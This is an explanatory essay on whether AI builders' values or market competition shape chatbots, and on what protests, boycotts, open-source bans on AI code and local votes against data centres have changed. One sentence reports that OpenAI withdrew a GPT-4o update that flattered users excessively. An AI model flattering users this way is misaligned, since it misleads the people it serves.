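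Grok is an extreme case, and leaders of other AI firms don't usually announce on social media that they are changing a chatbot's politics. But Google also deliberately built a value into a product, and the result went further than it wanted. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator drew German soldiers of the Second World War as black and Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range made no sense.

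### Would other builders have made the same thing?

The strongest rival explanation is that competition makes products alike whatever their makers believe. The economist Harold Hotelling gave the classic argument in 1929. Suppose 100 people sit evenly spaced along a beach and each walks to the nearer of two ice-cream sellers. If the sellers stand a quarter and three-quarters of the way along, each gets 50 customers. If the first moves to the 70th person, she gets everyone up to about the 72nd. The other seller moves in response, and they end up side by side in the middle. A company that wants to sell a chatbot to everyone has the same reason to avoid strong opinions.

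Much of the AI industry builds similar products. The leading chatbots have almost the same layout, and they all added web search, memory and coding agents within a short time of one another. Sean Goedecke argues that commercial software is valuable because it automates paid work, which implies that any company that wants the money will build automation. David Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots from different companies and found that most scored left of centre, which suggests shared causes such as similar training text. Customers can also push a product in a direction its makers regret. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings.

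Similar products don't refute the critics, though, because products would also be alike if most founders and engineers shared an outlook. Different products don't prove that values matter, either. Grok's politics could be a business decision to sell to people who dislike the other chatbots, just as a third ice-cream seller might go where the first two aren't.

Competition also pushes companies to improve only what customers notice. A programmer will soon see that one coding agent fails more often than another, so companies have to match each other on coding. Very few people will compare how two chatbots describe 3,991 politicians, so the makers' choices in areas like that, deliberate or careless, can persist for years. Those areas matter more when there are few models to choose from, so Buyl and colleagues would rather governments prevent a monopoly than try to enforce neutrality.

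Powerful customers can also replace the builders' values with their own. In July 2025 the White House issued "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that agencies should buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. Neumann and colleagues point out that the order treats system prompts as something officials can inspect. A company that rewrites its system prompt to win government contracts is expressing the government's values, even if its staff disagree with them.

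Cases in which two companies respond differently to the same customer are more revealing. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Google agreed that spring to let the military use Gemini for any lawful purpose. The difference is hard to attribute to the customer, which was the same both times. Anthropic may have hoped its refusal would win it admirers elsewhere, but that was less certain than the business it gave up.

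A 2023 experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of builders' values. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's list. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained two otherwise similar models, one on each list. They were about equally capable and gave similar answers to political questions, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test.

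That suggests that who writes the rules makes a modest difference, at least at one stage of building a small model. The comparison can't show whether research goals or the choice of what to sell matter, since Anthropic made those decisions for both models.

To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to follow many companies over time. They could repeat the Ghent study on every major release, with the same outside judge scoring all the descriptions, and record each company's main customers, the laws it works under and any change of owner or leader. If competition matters more, companies that sell to the same buyers should grow more alike, and a model's slant should move when its customers change. If the builders' values matter more, the differences between companies should survive competition and shift when new people take charge. The work would have to start soon, because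 companies usually withdraw old models within a few years, after which nobody can test them.

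## What has resistance to generative AI changed?

People who object to generative AI have signed letters, resigned, banned AI-written code, cancelled subscriptions and voted against data centres. Some of these protests only delayed a project. Others changed its terms, so the company carried on but accepted a limit, such as asking users before switching a feature on. A few changed its direction, so the company built something else or gave up. Most critics want a change of direction, which is the hardest result to get.

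### Google and military work

The 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven is the usual example of success. The protesters got most of what they asked for. Google let the contract lapse, and that June it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms.

Google's promises about weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts totaling up to $9 billion. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the promises from its principles. In 2026 it signed a deal that lets the military use Gemini on classified networks, despite a letter from its employees.

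The second letter also drew a much smaller share of the company's employees. More than 4,000 people opposed Maven when Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees, or nearly 5%. By 2026, about 1,000 of roughly 190,000 employees had signed the second letter, or about 0.5%.

The protest changed Google's direction for a few years, but its main effect on the Pentagon was a change of supplier. Maven continued under other contractors, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments, became the main one. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

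### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Unlike the Maven protesters, they didn't ask their own employers to give up a contract, which probably made the letter safer to sign and easier for executives to agree with.

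Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.

It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to this. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and a researcher's public resignation in September had also drawn far more attention to the dangers. The delay is short, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The signatories had addressed the government, where the reception was cooler. David Sacks, who advises President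 Trump, called the legislation that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 9 October 2026. In the Associated Press's report, OpenAI and the researchers gave very different accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

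The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the AI evaluator. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent to METR. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose disclosures are awkward for it. The effect on other staff is similar either way, because employees who can't tell which conversations with outside evaluators would get them fired have good reason to have fewer of them.

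### Why people who object often can't act

Engineers who object to their work face obstacles besides getting fired. David Gray Widder, a critic of "open" AI, led *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), a study of what software engineers do when their work troubles them. The researchers surveyed 115 people in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common worry, raised by 17 people.

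The outcome of an engineer's concern depended on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a fault in safety software for construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and fixed it. Another objected to rounding off map coordinates in a way that would wrongly deny some people insurance. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for borderline cases, but the client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A third worked on fraud prevention for a payday lender and thought the lending itself was wrong. He never raised it because it would have meant asking the founders to close the company, and he imagined them replying, "Alright, leave, I guess."

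Most objections to generative AI are about problems that engineers can't fix from inside an AI company. An engineer at one of these companies can file a bug report about a chatbot's bad medical advice, but not about a few firms having too much control over AI.

Resigning or turning down work doesn't always help either. One person who turned down a contract learned that the company had hired somebody else, and thought it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. But resigning can stop a project that depends on one person, and in a couple of cases the project probably ended when the engineer left. Whether people could leave depended partly on money and immigration status. One interviewee could leave because of an inheritance from a life insurance policy. Another pointed out that Indians on American H-1B work visas have only a short time to find a new job before they have to leave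 the country.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. A survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo is a better guide to that. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social effects of something they had worked on for their current employer, but most would turn a blind eye if asked to do something they thought was wrong.

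Product managers don't feel much freer than engineers, though engineers tend to see them as the people who decide whether a product ships. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, surveyed about 300 more, and found that they think of themselves as upholding standards their bosses set. They could review their own team's use of generative AI without asking anyone, but they needed support from above to delay a launch.

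The obvious answer is to act together, and Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, asked 44 American technology workers who had tried. Their employers had many ways to respond:

- One company shut down its internal chat system for several weeks.
- A start-up lost its investors' funding after a union campaign became public, and managers told staff that voting for the union would probably kill the company.
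- Another offered everyone money to leave. The remaining organisers and most of the other employees took it, and the union dissolved.

Some campaigns won higher pay, better healthcare, severance terms and limits on intrusive monitoring. Many of the organisers also wanted a say over what their companies built, including military technology, but the gains they listed were nearly all about working conditions. One organiser said the 2018 Google walkout, which 20,000 people joined, won nothing material straight away but inspired people at other companies to form unions. Three of the four researchers had been active in union campaigns, so they may have been inclined to look for such benefits.

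Engineers' bargaining power has probably fallen since Maven. One of Widder's interviewees said in 2022 that software developers could always find another job within a week or two, and so had a duty to be difficult about ethics. Some of the organisers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed had been out of work for more than a year. Coding agents may weaken it further, since a company that needs fewer engineers has less to fear from a walkout.

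### Software projects that refuse AI-written code

Volunteers who run open-source projects have a power that employees lack, because they can reject any contribution they like.

In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with the help of AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, adopted a rule that treats AI-generated code as "tainted" unless its core team approves it in writing. QEMU, a widely used program for running one computer system inside another, began refusing such code in June 2025. Its developers must certify that they have the right to submit their work, and they doubted anyone could do so for a model's output.

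At least some of these rules have lasted. Gentoo still had its ban nearly two years later, and in February 2026 it began moving its work off GitHub because GitHub kept pushing its AI assistant, Copilot. The developers of the programming language Zig, who also ban AI contributions, had left GitHub a few months earlier. Other projects allow AI under certain conditions. Since October 2025, Fedora, another version of Linux, has allowed AI help if contributors disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

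The bans are hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell whether a competent programmer used a model for a short piece of code. They also cover only part of what a project distributes. Gentoo's council couldn't do much about AI-written code in the thousands of outside programs that Gentoo packages.

The reasons for a restriction can change quickly, as they did at curl, a tool that nearly every connected device uses to transfer data. In January 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended cash rewards for reporting security flaws. People had been sending in plausible nonsense written by chatbots, and the share of reports that were real had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. But a few months earlier, he had fixed dozens of real bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools. By the spring, he was saying that good reports had largely replaced the junk, and that there were so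 many it was hard to keep up. Projects that ban AI because its output is poor will have to keep reconsidering their bans, unlike those that object on ethical grounds.

### Boycotts

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT, began early in 2026. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) calls it youth-led. Its organisers objected mainly to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. They deliberately targeted a single product. According to Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied boycott of many technology companies, QuitGPT's organisers believe the most effective boycotts in history were "narrow and easy".

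By June the campaign said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). On another campaign site, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the organisers say they inspired "millions" to delete the app. Both figures come from the campaign itself, and people who pledged may not have cancelled. Even 700,000 people would be fewer than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and all of them left, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, about a third of 1% of its annualised revenue in the autumn.

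QuitGPT's best moment came at the end of February, when OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day, and Claude went to the top of Apple's download chart. Within days Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, though it kept the agreement. Employees and journalists were also criticising the deal, so the campaign can claim only some of the credit for the change.

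In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argued that the companies were knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent, and that the government was too close to them to act. ChatGPT's weekly users still rose by a third between February and November. OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn, but most of it comes from businesses, and competition from Anthropic is a likelier cause than a consumer boycott.

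### Duolingo's "AI-first" plan

The language-learning app Duolingo is a better test, because its chief executive has said it lost users because of the backlash. In April 2025 Luis von Ahn told staff the company would be "AI-first". It would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams would get new staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Users attacked the company on TikTok and Instagram, and some posted screenshots of themselves deleting the app. The next month von Ahn said he didn't see AI replacing employees and the company was still hiring as fast as before.

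Duolingo had expected daily users in the second quarter to be 40% to 45% higher than a year earlier. They rose 40%, to 47.7 million, and von Ahn blamed the reaction to his memo for growth being at the bottom of that range. Growth of 45% would have meant about 49.4 million, so the backlash reduced daily users by at most about 1.7 million, or 3.5%, and probably by less. Growth had been slowing before the memo, from 51% at the end of 2024 to 49% in early 2025, and it slowed again to 36% in the third quarter. Revenue rose 41% in the second quarter.

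The protest had a measurable effect and made von Ahn more careful about what he said, but it didn't make Duolingo give up AI.

### Features that became optional

Complaints work better when they are about one feature. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which takes screenshots every few seconds so that an AI can search them later. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on new computers designed for AI. Security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data. Within three weeks Microsoft said Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, then postponed the launch. When Recall reached most of these computers in April 2025, it was optional, better protected and removable.

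In December 2025 Mozilla's new chief executive said that Firefox, a browser known for privacy, would become an "AI browser", and many users objected. Mozilla promised a single switch to block all the browser's AI features and released it in February 2026.

Microsoft and Mozilla both kept their AI features and gave users a choice about them, which is most of what Anil Dash asks for when he complains that companies force AI on people. Neither company gave up much. Microsoft lost some future usage of a feature it hadn't yet released, and Firefox users who want no AI wouldn't have used Mozilla's AI features anyway.

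### Votes against data centres

Voters can stop physical projects such as data centres. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, including all 21 in Ohio. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against data centres, and that more than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions.

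These votes differ a lot in legal force. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes several types:

| Type of measure | Example | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Granville, Urbana and Piqua, Ohio | Any data centre in the city |
| Limit on size | Conneaut and Sunbury, Ohio | Data centres using more than 25 megawatts |
| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | Any development costing more than $450 million |
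| Refusal of one site | Eldorado Valley, Nevada | That site |
| Advisory question | New Jersey, and several in Illinois | Nobody |

A 25-megawatt limit would allow about 22,000 H100-equivalents to run, at the rate OpenAI's data centres used power in 2025. That would serve plenty of ordinary businesses, but OpenAI was using about 1.7 million.

In Piqua, a city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents voted to ban data centres and to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The courts may have to decide whether a ban can stop a project that officials have already supported. Elsewhere the votes were often precautionary. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, an opinion piece sympathetic to the opponents, Ruddock (2026) notes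 that some votes rejected an existing project, while others came from places that had watched what happened to their neighbours.

State action matters more than a city's ban because it applies beyond the city limits. New York has imposed the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centres, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, a guide for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods. Maine's legislature had earlier passed a moratorium on centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*. The incoming governors of Maine, Georgia and Texas have called for pauses.

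In Ohio, campaigners hope to put a state constitutional amendment banning big data centers to voters next year. They have had some success in court. *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (Kasler, 2026) reports a unanimous ruling for Trenton residents who wanted a vote. But *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) explains that the number of signatures the amendment needs depends on turnout in the last election for governor. This year's turnout was a record, so campaigners will have to collect more.

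It is unclear how much of this is resistance to generative AI. Voters complained mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, and they might have made the same complaints about a steelworks. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company called Verb, argued that people who say they oppose data centres and AI are using AI themselves, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers* (2026). He is probably right about many of them. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and about half of American adults use chatbots. If voters use chatbots at the same rate, at least a quarter of voters both use them and would oppose a local data centre.

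That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a person can want electricity but not a power station at the end of the road, and can reasonably ask for lower bills or a different site in return. But the votes don't show support for the critics' views on concentrated power or the industry's values, because those weren't on the ballot.

### Does resistance just move AI elsewhere?

The main argument against this resistance is that it only moves the activity elsewhere. When Google left Maven, Palantir took over the work. Someone who deletes ChatGPT can install Claude or Gemini right away. A programmer whose contribution Gentoo rejects can offer it to Fedora, and a company that can't build in Piqua can look for land in the next county.

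The argument is right about the outcome of Maven but doesn't account for what many of the protesters wanted. Their letter was about what their own company should do. When someone else makes a weapon, people who only refused to make it haven't failed, but people who wanted to prevent it have. The QuitGPT organisers can also count a switch to Claude as a success, since their quarrel is with OpenAI. People who object to a few firms controlling AI can't, because the customer has only moved from one of those firms to another.

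Data centres become harder to relocate as more places refuse them. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. If those states blocked a third of the capacity planned there, and companies moved two-thirds of the blocked capacity to other states, the country would lose only 5% of its planned capacity. But Texas was one of the states expected to take the relocated projects, and in September its outgoing governor told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits.

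Moving also takes time. If chips with a useful life of six years sit in a warehouse for six months while their owner finds a new site, they lose a twelfth of their value to the owner, and perhaps more, because newer chips make them obsolete. Opponents can therefore impose costs without stopping a project. McGuireWoods puts the value of the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed at $64 billion. That figure is probably out of date, because the research group Data Center Watch published the same total in 2025, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If so, the value of delayed projects was already more than twice that of blocked projects before the latest wave of votes.

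The growth in AI use doesn't prove that resistance failed, because nobody knows how fast use would have grown without it. Duolingo kept growing through the backlash against it, but ended up with fewer users than it would otherwise have had. A loss of a few per cent is hard to see in a market that grows by a third in nine months.

Delay may even work against some of the critics' aims. If new data centres become harder to build, the existing ones become more valuable, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own most of them. Delay would hurt newcomers without data centres more. Opponents could reduce this problem by asking for looser terms for smaller projects. Ohio's 25-megawatt limits already do this, although the people who wrote them were probably concerned about their electricity bills.
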